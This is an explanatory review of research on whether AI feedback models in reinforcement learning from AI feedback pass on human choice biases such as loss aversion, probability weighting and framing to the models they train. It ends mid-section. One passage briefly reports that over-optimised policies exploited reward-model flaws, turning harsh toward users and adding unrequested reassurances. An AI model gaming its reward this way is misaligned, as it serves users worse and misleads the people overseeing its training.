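# Whether AI feedback models inherit human choice biases such as loss aversion

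## Training from AI feedback, and the human choice biases in question

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback trains a language model on another language model's judgments. It adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid annotators compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Human comparisons take time and money, so since 2022 developers have given a growing share of the work to language models, which can make the same comparisons in bulk.

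Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have documented several ways in which people's choices regularly depart from the textbook theory of rational decision. People give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and change their choices when the same outcomes are described differently. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and many are trained further on people's judgments, so they may have picked up these habits. A model with these habits might pass them on when it grades another model's answers. Whether this happens is an empirical question. There is a separate dispute about whether it would be bad, since a person who hates losing money is not obviously making a mistake.

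### From two answers to a trained model

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train an assistant, without human labels of harm, to refuse harmful requests and explain why. In place of those labels they wrote a constitution, a short list of principles in ordinary English. In a preparatory phase, an assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

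The fine-tuned model then produces two answers to a prompt. Another model, the feedback model, receives a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, one principle and the two answers. The shortest principle is "Please choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless." Each comparison uses one of this stage's sixteen principles, drawn at random, because a mixture gave more robust results than using the same principle for every label.

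The outcome is a preference label, which records that one answer is better than the other. In this system the label is a pair of probabilities. The researchers measure how likely the feedback model is to continue the text with "(A)" and with "(B)", then scale the two numbers to add up to one. A label of 0.7 against 0.3 therefore records how strongly the model prefers an answer as well as which one it prefers. These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When Bai and colleagues had the feedback model reason in writing before it answered, its probabilities moved close to 0 and 1, so they limited them to between 40 and 60 percent. Without that step, the trained models learned to give more extreme responses. The confidence of the labels therefore affected the final model too, which matters for any bias that appears as a slight preference for one answer.

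The feedback model also varied. The main experiments used a base model, which has been pretrained on text but not trained further. The variant with written reasoning used an assistant that had already learned from human feedback. If human choice biases come more from one of these training stages than the other, the two feedback models may not share them.

A developer can ask the feedback model which answer is better without giving it a constitution. Even with a constitution, none of the sixteen principles specifies how to weigh a possible loss against a possible gain, or a remote chance against a likely one. Where two answers differ on such a point, the feedback model's choice depends on its default weighting. The wording of a principle can also affect the labels. A model asked for the less harmful answer may favour cautious advice, and its labels would then look loss-averse although the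 caution came from the instruction. To tell these causes apart, a researcher would have to vary the principle and check whether the preference for caution persists.

A label covers one pair of answers, whereas training requires a score for any answer at all. The reward model, which learns from the labels, supplies that score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, set out the usual assumption behind it, the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. Then

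P(y₁ is preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73 percent chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under this formula. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding ten points to every reward changes no prediction.

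Running the same formula backwards gives the reward gap implied by a bias in the labels. Suppose a feedback model favours the more cautious of two answers 60 to 40, where an even-handed judge would split 50 to 50. A reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, fits those labels exactly. The labels come without reasons, so a consistent preference for caution affects the reward model's scores in the same way as a real difference in quality.

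Last comes the policy, the model that the whole exercise is meant to improve. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the model it was trained from, and the KL term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from that model's. A larger τ keeps the policy closer to π_ref. The penalty exists because reward models have flaws, which a policy tends to exploit under strong optimisation. When Bai and colleagues trained their policies too much, for example, the policies became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurances about the user's worth to most replies, which no principle had called for.

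The first system of this kind was a hybrid. Its reward model learned from 182,831 comparisons by the feedback model about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback in summarisation and in both helpful and harmless dialogue. It also tested a direct variant with no reward model, in which the feedback model scores the policy's answers during training. Direct preference optimisation also skips the reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) places these methods beside training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a piece of code. Choice biases have little scope to affect verifiable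 rewards, because whether an answer is correct does not depend on anyone's attitude to losses. They have more scope to affect judgements of open-ended advice, and AI judging has been spreading to such tasks. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes its extension from preference labels to the evaluation of models and to rewards based on written rubrics, for tasks without a checkable answer.

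### Prospect theory and a gamble worked through

Expected utility theory, the textbook theory of choice under risk, multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people actually choose. As *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) explains, people rarely think about a bet in terms of their total wealth, and instead think of gains and losses from a reference point, usually the present state of affairs. The impact of each further dollar shrinks with distance from that point, so the step from 100 to 200 dollars feels larger than the step from 1,100 to 1,200. Losses also count for more than gains of the same size. Most undergraduates in one sample would risk 10 dollars on a coin toss only if they could win at least 30.

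The version with formulas in general use today is the one that Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put forward. The value of a gain or loss x is

v(x) = x^α if x ≥ 0, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α if x < 0.

The exponent α sets the curvature. Below 1 it makes people cautious about gains and venturesome about losses. The multiplier λ is the coefficient of loss aversion: at λ = 1 a loss weighs as much as an equal gain, and at λ = 2 it weighs twice as much. (The original formula allows separate exponents for gains and losses, but the median estimates came out the same.)

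Probabilities go through a function of their own:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

The function leaves probabilities unchanged when γ = 1, but raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones when γ is below 1. Losses use the same formula with their own parameter, δ. For a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, the overall value is the weighted value of the gain plus the weighted value of the loss. For gambles with many outcomes, the function applies to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least a given amount.

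Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure sums of money. The median values were α = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 for gains and δ = 0.69 for losses. At these settings, a 5 percent chance of a gain counts as about 13 percent and a 90 percent chance as about 71 percent. The raw choices show the same pattern. The median student valued a 5 percent chance of 100 dollars at 14 dollars, nearly three times its expected value, but a 95 percent chance of the same prize at only 78 dollars. The λ of 2.25 has become the standard human benchmark for loss aversion, although it comes from only 25 people. Individual answers were also noisy. When a gamble was repeated in another session, the correlation between the students' first and second valuations averaged 0.55.

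An even chance of winning 150 dollars or losing 100 has an expected value of 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100, or +25 dollars, so anyone who cared only about averages would accept it. The table applies the 1992 formulas to this gamble, first with the median parameters and then with λ lowered to 1.1 and the other parameters unchanged.

| Step | λ = 2.25 | λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning 150 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
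| Value of losing 100 | −129.5 | −63.3 |
| Gain after weighting (0.5 counts as 0.42) | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| Loss after weighting (0.5 counts as 0.45) | −58.8 | −28.7 |
| Value of the gamble | about −24 | about +6 |
| Decision | refuse | accept |

The bottom figures are in units of subjective value. In money, the first person would find the gamble as bad as a sure loss of roughly 15 dollars, and the second would find it as good as a sure gain of about 7. A person accepts the gamble when λ is below about 1.32. A single refusal is weak evidence of how loss averse someone is, because a λ of 1.4 and a λ of 2.25 both lead to refusal. Experimenters have to vary the stakes to find the point at which a person starts accepting.

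In the formula, the gain needed to offset a loss depends on the curvature and the weighting function as well as on λ. With the median parameters, a possible gain of about 274 dollars is needed to offset an even chance of losing 100. When the experimenters raised the gain step by step, the students typically accepted the gamble at 202 dollars. The fitted curve is a compromise across many gambles, and the estimate of λ depends partly on the curvature and weighting function estimated along with it. The same is true when a researcher estimates λ for a language model.

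### The same outcomes in other words

Expected utility theory also assumes that a choice should not depend on how the options are described, a principle economists call invariance. A framing effect violates invariance because the choice changes when the description changes, even though the outcomes stay the same.

In the best-known medical example, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*) asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reprints the wording. Some respondents read that 90 of 100 people live through surgery and the period after it, while others read that 10 of 100 die. Radiation carried no immediate risk, but fewer of its patients were alive after five years (22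 of 100, against 34 for surgery). Of the respondents given survival figures, 18 percent preferred radiation, compared with 44 percent of those given mortality figures. The effect was as large among experienced physicians as among the clinic patients.

Prospect theory offers an explanation. The mortality version describes radiation's advantage as cutting the risk of immediate death from 10 percent to zero, and the survival version describes it as raising survival from 90 percent to 100. The first carries more weight because people see it as avoiding a loss. Framing effects are easier to test for than loss aversion because an experimenter can show them without a formula or a human benchmark, using only two equivalent descriptions and a choice that differs between them.

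### Choosing, judging and predicting

Suppose a user describes the gamble above to a chatbot and asks whether to take it. A language model could show loss aversion here in three roles.

The model could be the one choosing, in which case an experimenter offers it a gamble and records whether it accepts. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) is a study of this type from the bank NatWest and University College London. The researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to name the sure sum it would treat as equal in value to each of a series of gambles. They fitted the parameters of prospect theory to its replies and concluded that it was risk-neutral. The model wins and loses nothing in such a test, so the researchers are measuring a pattern in its answers.

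A feedback model judges replies. It might compare two replies to a user considering a bet, one recommending the bet because it is favourable on average, the other advising against it because losing would hurt more than winning would please. Loss aversion would appear as a consistent preference for the second reply when the two are equally clear, accurate and polite. Framing effects are harder to detect in this role, because wording is part of what the judge is supposed to assess. A preference for a reply that mentions 90 percent survival over one that mentions 10 percent mortality might only reflect consideration for a frightened patient. A cleaner test would change the description in the user's question, leave both replies untouched, and check whether the verdict changes.

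In the remaining role, the model predicts what people would choose. "Most people would turn this bet down" is then probably the correct answer, and a λ close to the human one is a sign of accuracy. The model would be wrong if it exaggerated or missed human loss aversion.

A language model's own choices, its predictions of people's choices, and its judgments of replies need not show the same bias. A bookmaker with no fear of losses can predict very well which bets customers will refuse, and a timid financial adviser may still recommend shares to a client with thirty years to retirement. Similarly, a model might accept a gamble for itself, predict that people would decline it, and, as a judge, prefer whichever reply explains the arithmetic better. Finding a bias in one role is a reason to look for it in the others, but doesn't establish that it is there.

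Instructions can also combine judging with predicting. One principle in *Constitutional AI* has the feedback model pick the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give, so the model judges replies by predicting what an idealised person would say. If the instruction specified a typical customer instead, the same model might bring the customer's loss aversion into its labels while doing exactly what the developer asked.

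Whether a feedback model counts as biased depends on the standard used, so a finding of bias means little unless its author names that standard. Liu and colleagues describe AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human would prefer one answer with a model's proxy for that probability, and what matters to them is how well the proxy matches human judgment. By that standard, a feedback model with a loss-aversion coefficient of λ = 1 is biased if it replaces annotators with λ = 2.25. If the standard is expected value, the annotators are the ones who are biased.

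### The chain from a model's bias to its pupil

Full inheritance would mean that a policy ends up with a human choice bias because its feedback model had one. Three claims have to hold for that:

1. The feedback model has the bias.
2. The bias shows in its preference labels.
3. Training on those labels passes the bias to the policy.

Each step can fail on its own. If GPT-4o's risk-neutral replies are typical of that model, it would have no bias about risk to pass on. A feedback model with a strong aversion to losses might still produce neutral labels, either because the constitution overrides its default or because the answers it compares don't differ in how they handle risk. The second reason may apply to *Constitutional AI*, where all the AI comparisons concerned prompts chosen to draw out harmful replies. Even if the labels do carry the bias, human labels in the same dataset may dilute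 it, or the KL penalty may keep the policy close to its starting point.

The third claim is also easy to accept on too little evidence. A policy that is loss-averse after training may have been loss-averse before it. In one of the set-ups that Lee and colleagues tested, the feedback model and the untrained policy were the same model, so any bias they shared at the end could have been there from the start. To attribute the bias to the labels, a researcher would need to measure the policy before and after training, and compare it with a second copy trained on labels that don't favor loss-averse choices.

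The first claim, on the other hand, matters less than its place in the chain suggests. A feedback model that accepts every favourable gamble for itself can still produce labels that lean towards caution, for example because it is predicting what cautious users would prefer, and the policy learns from those labels. Researchers have mostly measured the model's own choices, but finding no bias there does not guarantee that its labels are unbiased.

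## Loss aversion and probability weighting in models' choices between gambles

Researchers usually test whether a language model is loss averse by offering it gambles and fitting prospect theory's formulas to its answers. This gives a loss-aversion coefficient, λ, which they can compare with the human estimate of 2.25. Published values for models range from 0.01 to 1,000. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, but the extreme values are due in good part to how the researchers posed the questions and fitted the curve.

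### From a model's answers to a fitted curve

The simplest way to calculate λ uses a coin toss with a fixed prize and a possible loss that rises a dollar at a time. If a model that can win 6 dollars accepts a possible loss of 4 dollars but refuses one of 5, λ lies between 6/5 and 6/4. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses the average of the two ratios, 1.35. This calculation assumes that value is proportional to money and that a 50 percent chance has the same weight for a gain as for a loss.

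To estimate the curvature and the weighting function as well, researchers often ask for certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the sure sum that a chooser finds as good as a gamble. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, showed a model each gamble beside seven sure amounts, which it could accept or reject. They then used a second list with finer steps around the point where the model switched from accepting to rejecting, and took the midpoint of the remaining gap as the certainty equivalent. After 56 gambles, a regression finds the parameter values that predict certainty equivalents closest to the model's. GPT-4o often misjudged the amounts on such lists when the gamble was unfavourable, so the NatWest and University College London team, in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, dropped the lists and asked it directly for the worst sum it would accept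 in place of the gamble.

Researchers estimate the weighting curve from gambles with different odds. If a model values a 5 percent chance of 100 dollars at well above 5 dollars, the fitted curve has to give that chance a weight above 5 percent. The curve's shape can't be estimated from coin tosses alone, because the odds are always 50 percent.

A third method collects many choices between a gamble and a sure amount and fits a formula for the probability of each choice:

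P(gamble) = σ(β · [V(gamble) − V(sure)])

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and V is an option's value under prospect theory. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably choices follow the difference in value. At β = 0 the model picks at random, and at a very high β it nearly always picks the option with the higher value. Fitting means finding the values of λ, β and the curvature that make the recorded choices most probable.

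### Why the estimates are fragile

When every outcome is a loss, only the product of λ and β affects choices under this formula, so the two cannot be estimated separately. For example, consider a choice between a sure loss of 4 dollars and an even chance of losing 10 or nothing. Without curvature or weighting, the gamble is worth −5λ and the sure loss −4λ, and β multiplies the difference of −λ. A chooser with λ = 2 and β = 1 therefore takes the gamble 12 percent of the time. So does a chooser with λ = 1 and β = 2, who has no loss aversion but chooses more consistently. Separating the two parameters requires a mixed gamble, which has both a possible gain and a possible loss. Offered an even chance of winning 10 dollars or losing 6, the first chooser accepts 27 percent of the time and the second 98 percent.

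Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people three basic pairs of gambles, in gain and loss versions, and got unstable parameter estimates for both groups. For several models, the standard formula gave λ = 1000 and β = 1000, the highest value the fit allowed. For people, one version of the formula gave a value exponent of 0.04, which would mean extreme risk aversion. Another version, with separate consistency parameters for gains and losses, fitted the same choices about as well but gave 0.87. Ge and colleagues made the second version their main one and advised readers to treat the fitted parameters as rough descriptions.

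λ is also hard to estimate when a model chooses very consistently. If it accepts every coin toss above some ratio of gain to loss and refuses every one below it, λ could lie anywhere between the highest ratio it refused and the lowest it accepted. The weighting parameter, γ, is hard to estimate for the same reason. GPT-5.1's γ was 0.81 when Ge and colleagues stated the probabilities, which suggests that it overweights small ones. When they showed it a list of past outcomes instead, its γ was 0.99, almost no distortion. Yet in both conditions its choices were close to those that would maximise the expected payoff.

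In the same study, conversational models often changed their choice when the two gambles swapped places, while models trained in mathematical reasoning barely did. If the gamble always comes second, a model that favours the first option will look loss averse. Swapping the order on half the trials cancels this preference, but the remaining inconsistency lowers the fitted β.

Some of the test questions may also be in the training data. The 1992 experiment's gambles and the median human answers to them have been in print for decades, so a model could repeat those answers without evaluating the gambles. The NatWest and University College London researchers estimated λ from different gambles, from a dataset that contains no human certainty equivalents to memorise. Ge and colleagues altered the classic problems. Despite these precautions, a model could still recognise the type of problem and apply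 the textbook advice to calculate the expected value.

### The first fits, in 2024

Two papers from 2024 set the pattern for this research, although the models they tested are now several generations old. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, adapted lists of paired lotteries that economists had used with Vietnamese households. In the loss aversion list, option A has smaller stakes than option B. In the first row, A is an even chance of winning $12 or losing $2, and B is an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10. Further down, A gets worse and B's loss shrinks, until in the seventh row A is winning $0.50 or losing $4 and B is winning $15 or losing $5. The model names the last row in which it would still choose A, and a later row means a higher λ. Over 300 runs, λ averaged 1.48 for GPT-4 Turbo, 2.33 for Google's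 Gemini 1.0 Pro and 6.32 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The human comparison sample averaged 3.47, with a standard deviation larger than its mean.

The list is too coarse to show that Claude's 6.32 reflects extraordinary loss aversion. With Claude's fitted curvature, choosing A through row 6 fits any λ from about 4.8 to 13.5. The method records the midpoint, about 9.2, which is also the highest value in Claude's results. Choosing A only through row 5 would have given about 4.2. The prompt asked for a number from 1 to 6 and forbade any explanation, so a habit of answering with high numbers would be indistinguishable from loss aversion.

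The same runs produced a weighting curve for each model, fitted with a slightly different formula from the 1992 one. On those curves, a 5 percent chance counts as about 10 percent for Claude, 7 percent for Gemini and 3 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, so GPT-4 Turbo underweighted small chances, which people tend to overweight. When Jia and colleagues described a person of a certain age, sex and education and told the model to consider that person's risk preferences, Claude's λ fell to 2.60 and GPT-4 Turbo began to overweight small chances. But a model given that instruction is closer to predicting someone else's choices than to making its own.

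Ross and colleagues first tested nine models for competence, which required switching consistently between accepting and rejecting as the sure amounts changed. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed. Both were less loss averse than people. GPT-4 was also risk-averse towards losses, which people typically are not. Given a choice between a sure loss of 50 dollars and an even chance of losing 100, most people take the chance, but GPT-4's fitted curve favours the sure loss. GPT-4 Turbo resembled people here, but it judged losses less reliably and sometimes made riskier choices than its stated strategy implied. Neither model distorted the probabilities of gains, but GPT-4 Turbo distorted the probabilities of losses more than people do.

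The NatWest and University College London team noticed that λ in these fits was much less precise than the other parameters, and suspected that the set included no mixed gambles. Ross and colleagues describe their gambles as including mixed gains and losses, so the suspicion may be wrong, but the identification problem would produce an imprecise λ.

They also tried to change GPT-4's attitude to risk. Telling it to be loss averse had no reliable effect, but showing it one worked example did. GPT-4's curves also differed depending on whether it played a person of a given age or advised one. Advising is closer to a feedback model's task than gambling is, and when GPT-4 gave advice, it recommended less loss aversion to senior citizens than to teenagers or the middle-aged.

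### Estimates for later models

In later models, λ mostly falls between 1 and 2. The NatWest and University College London team found that GPT-4o's λ and probability weighting parameters did not differ significantly from 1. Their prompt ended by telling GPT-4o to think step by step, which encourages it to calculate the expected value. On gambles with only gains or only losses, its certainty equivalents matched the expected values almost exactly.

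*Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (Yee and Sharma) reports loss-aversion coefficients (λ) between 1.12 and 1.90 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The project included 24,000 pairings of a simulated investor with a scenario. *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026) describes the experiments more fully. Every gamble gave an even chance of losing $100 or winning some other amount. The financial scenarios used invented companies and prices so that the models could not recall real ones.

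The prompts gave each simulated investor one of six profiles, none of them neutral. The λ of 1.12 came from the "rational" profile, which described an analytical investor who decides on expected values, so it mainly shows that the models can follow such an instruction. A profile describing an investor who finds losses particularly painful raised λ to 3.00. Changing the profile therefore moved λ by 1.88, more than the gap between 1.12 and the human benchmark. The wording of a constitution might shift a feedback model in a similar way, although no model in this experiment was judging answers.

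The models showed loss aversion in the gambles, but not every behavior that economists connect with it. Human investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Yee and Koh's measure of this habit is about 1.6 in people, but it was no higher than 0.21 in the models under any profile. Their measure of probability weighting was unreliable, because repeated measurements agreed less closely than the usual standard requires. The estimates were also much noisier when the models' output was more random, at a sampling temperature of 1.0 (a common setting that Ross and colleagues also used), than at 0.7 or below.

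Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested newer models with a design that addresses several of the objections above. In June 2026 they collected choices from nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.3. They ran each model as 30 simulated participants, each making 90 choices between a coin toss and a sure amount, with stakes from 20 pence to 12 pounds. A third of the tosses mixed a gain with a loss, a third involved only gains and a third only losses. The toss came first on half the trials.

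Their estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. The highest was for Llama 4 Maverick, but none of the formulas fitted that model's choices well, so it is weak evidence of loss aversion. When the researchers also varied how much of the earlier questioning two models could see, λ was 1.07 to 1.28 for Kimi K2.5 and 1.005 to 1.04 for GPT-5 Nano. These values are reliably above 1 but far below the human estimates of 2.25 and 1.96, the [second] of which Marks and Vollberg cite from a recent meta-analysis. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which also used mixed coin tosses, similarly reports a λ of about 1 for the versions of the open model Qwen3 that reason before answering.

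Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose a given sum, using a separate prompt for each amount. Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the opposite of the human pattern. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway to the bottom. When Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 Nano rated all the amounts together, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. GPT-5 Nano then no longer rated gains more strongly, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly. How a model values a loss can thus depend on whether it has other amounts to compare it with. Most preference labels come from comparisons, but some feedback models score answers one at a time, and the two procedures might treat gains and losses differently.

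Every toss in this study had even odds, so it doesn't test probability weighting. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence on that in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders, and fitted a utility to each state. They then did the same for lotteries over these states and compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes. If a model takes probabilities at face value, the two values should match. The gap between them shrank as models grew larger, including for lotteries with unstated odds, such as which party wins an election, where the model had to supply the probabilities itself.

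This is a trend towards expected utility rather than exact agreement with it, and it does not show whether models are loss averse. A model could assign a far more extreme utility to losing 100 dollars than to winning 100 and still average those utilities correctly. The finding therefore suggests that probability weighting weakens in more capable models, but showing that λ is near 1 would require separate evidence from mixed gambles.

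### When words replace the numbers

In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue against fitting prospect theory to language models' choices in this way. They gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries, 256 times each, and checked how well the theory described the choices before interpreting its parameters. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, failed the check. For the other five, the loss-aversion parameter λ was 0.01 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.57 for Mistral 7B, 1.21 for Qwen2.5 32B, 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.00 for GPT-5 Mini.

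They next replaced the probabilities in the lotteries with words. For each model, they found the numerical chance that it treated as equal to each of 14 expressions, such as "likely" and "doubtful", and then used the expressions that roughly matched the original probabilities. If a model had a stable attitude to losses, its λ should have stayed about the same. The curvature stayed fairly steady in most models, but λ and the weighting parameter shifted, especially in the smaller ones. The changes followed no pattern that the researchers could interpret.

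This result is good evidence that a λ estimated from numerical gambles may not carry over to ordinary prose. That matters for feedback models because the advice they grade is more likely to contain words like "unlikely" than figures like "a 25 percent chance". The result is weaker evidence that models differ from people, because Wang and colleagues ran no matching human experiment, and people may also choose differently when the odds are vague.

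Some of the spread in their λ values probably comes from the method. Their formula has no rationality parameter, which amounts to fixing β at 1, so unusually noisy or steady choices affect the estimates of the other parameters instead. They also switched reasoning off in the open models and forbade GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to calculate expected values, on the grounds that economists ask human subjects for quick, intuitive answers. GPT-5 Mini's λ of 4.00 was measured under that ban. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model of the same family, had a λ of at most 1.04 in Marks and Vollberg's study, which had no such ban. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but to predict how a feedback model will behave, developers should test it with the same freedom to reason that it will have when it labels answers.

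### What a good fit with λ near 1 means

In Marks and Vollberg's main experiment, prospect theory fitted the choices of eight of the nine models best, even though their λ values clustered around 1. This is possible because prospect theory has other parts besides loss aversion. The table shows how the fit improved as the formula gained parameters. The scores are BIC values, which reward accuracy and penalise each added parameter. Lower scores are better.

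| Model | Expected value only | Curvature added, λ fixed at 1 | λ free | Separate curvatures for gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 879 | 886 | 872 | 736 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,382 | 1,119 | 1,044 | 1,028 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,560 | 1,250 | 1,134 | 1,095 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1,890 | 1,335 | 1,273 | 1,280 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2,055 | 1,352 | 1,292 | 1,298 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,521 | 2,158 | 2,147 | 2,041 |
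| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,234 | 3,028 | 3,013 | 2,832 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,527 | 3,370 | 2,709 | 2,681 |

For six of the eight models, adding curvature to the value function improves the fit most. Curvature makes a sure 5 pounds worth more than an even chance of 10, although the averages are equal. Letting the loss-aversion parameter λ vary helps much less, except for GPT-4o-mini. That model took the gamble more than half the time even when the gamble's expected value was lower than the sure amount, so its choices are hard to describe as loss averse.

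The small improvement from λ could come from how models choose when the gamble and the sure option have equal expected values. A chooser who cared only about expected value would be indifferent, but all the models except GPT-4o-mini preferred the sure option, taking the gamble only 11 to 38 percent of the time. A λ barely above 1 can reproduce this preference if β is high. With λ = 1.05, β = 20 and no curvature, the formula predicts that a model accepts an even chance of winning or losing 5 pounds, which has an expected value of zero, 8 percent of the time. If the prize is 6 pounds and the possible loss is still 5, the predicted rate is more than 99 percent.

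The results were close to this pattern in a second experiment, in which the models decided whether to buy a stock before a news event. The models almost always chose the option with the higher expected value and declined to buy when the two options were equal. When GPT-5 Nano saw each stock separately, expected value alone predicted 86 percent of its choices, and expected value and λ together predicted all of them. The researchers were willing to interpret only one estimate of λ from this experiment, which was 1.007 for Kimi K2.5.

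Human loss aversion departs much further from expected value than the caution of most of the newer models in these experiments. These models would accept an even chance of winning 150 dollars or losing 100, which the median student of 1992 would refuse. They would be cautious only about bets with little or no average gain.

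## Framing effects in models' choices

A model that gives losses no extra weight can still choose differently when a problem mentions losses instead of gains. Kahneman and Tversky showed this kind of switch in people in 1979 with two problems. In the gain problem, a person receives 1,000 dollars and then chooses between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of winning 1,000 or nothing. In the loss problem, the person receives 2,000 dollars and then chooses between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. The table shows the total the person ends up with in each case.

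| Problem | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 | 1,000 or 2,000, with even odds |
| Loss | 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 | 1,000 or 2,000, with even odds |

The two problems have identical outcomes, so someone who thinks only about final amounts should make the same choice in both. But most people take the sure 500 in the gain problem and gamble in the loss problem.

In prospect theory, the curvature of the value function is enough to produce the switch from risk aversion for gains to risk seeking for losses. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, 1,000 dollars has only 1.84 times the subjective value of 500. Before any probability weighting, an even chance of 1,000 therefore counts for 0.92 times as much as a sure 500. This makes the gamble slightly less attractive than the sure option for gains and slightly less painful for losses. The loss-aversion coefficient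 λ multiplies both options in the loss problem and cancels out, so the λ values near 1 that researchers have fitted to newer models do not rule out a framing effect.

### Classic questions and earlier models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put this pair and 15 other classic questions to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, released between 2022 and 2024. Each prompt contained both problems, with an instruction to treat them separately. The researchers ran each question 100 times per model. They called an answer human-like if it matched most people's choice. For this pair, they defined the rational answer as taking the sure option both times.

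GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like answer every time. Llama 3 70B took the sure option both times in every run. The amounts were the same as in 1979, so the three human-like models may have been repeating a textbook example. They were less human-like on the other questions from prospect theory. On a question about loss aversion, GPT-4 gave only rational answers, while Claude 3 Opus gave the human-like one in 66 percent of runs and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 88 percent. On a question about probability weighting, none of the four models ever gave the human-like answer.

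Six of the sixteen questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to risk. The other ten concerned beliefs, such as how much a small sample proves, and had statistically correct answers. The large recent models gave human-like answers to preference questions 27 percentage points more often than their predecessors, and rational answers to belief questions 41 points more often. Larger models gave rational answers to preference questions 33 points less often than smaller models of the same generation, but the corresponding increase in human-like answers was not statistically significant. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback partly explains the preference results.

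Two tasks with charts, whose answers a model was unlikely to have memorised, showed the same pattern. When forecasting the next value of a random series, larger models were fairly accurate, while smaller ones exaggerated how long past movements would last. When investing after seeing a stock chart, larger models relied more on its eye-catching parts, as people do. The comparison by size is still uncertain because there were only six preference questions and the researchers counted GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4 without having its parameter count.

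They also tried to correct the biases. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who applies expected utility theory raised the share of rational answers by about 4 points on questions about preferences and 3 points on questions about beliefs. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not improve the answers further. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, lowered the share of rational answers to the three prospect theory questions by 29 points. A developer who lists biases in a constitution to forbid them could also make a model's answers less rational, at least with models of that period.

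### Gambles with the signs reversed

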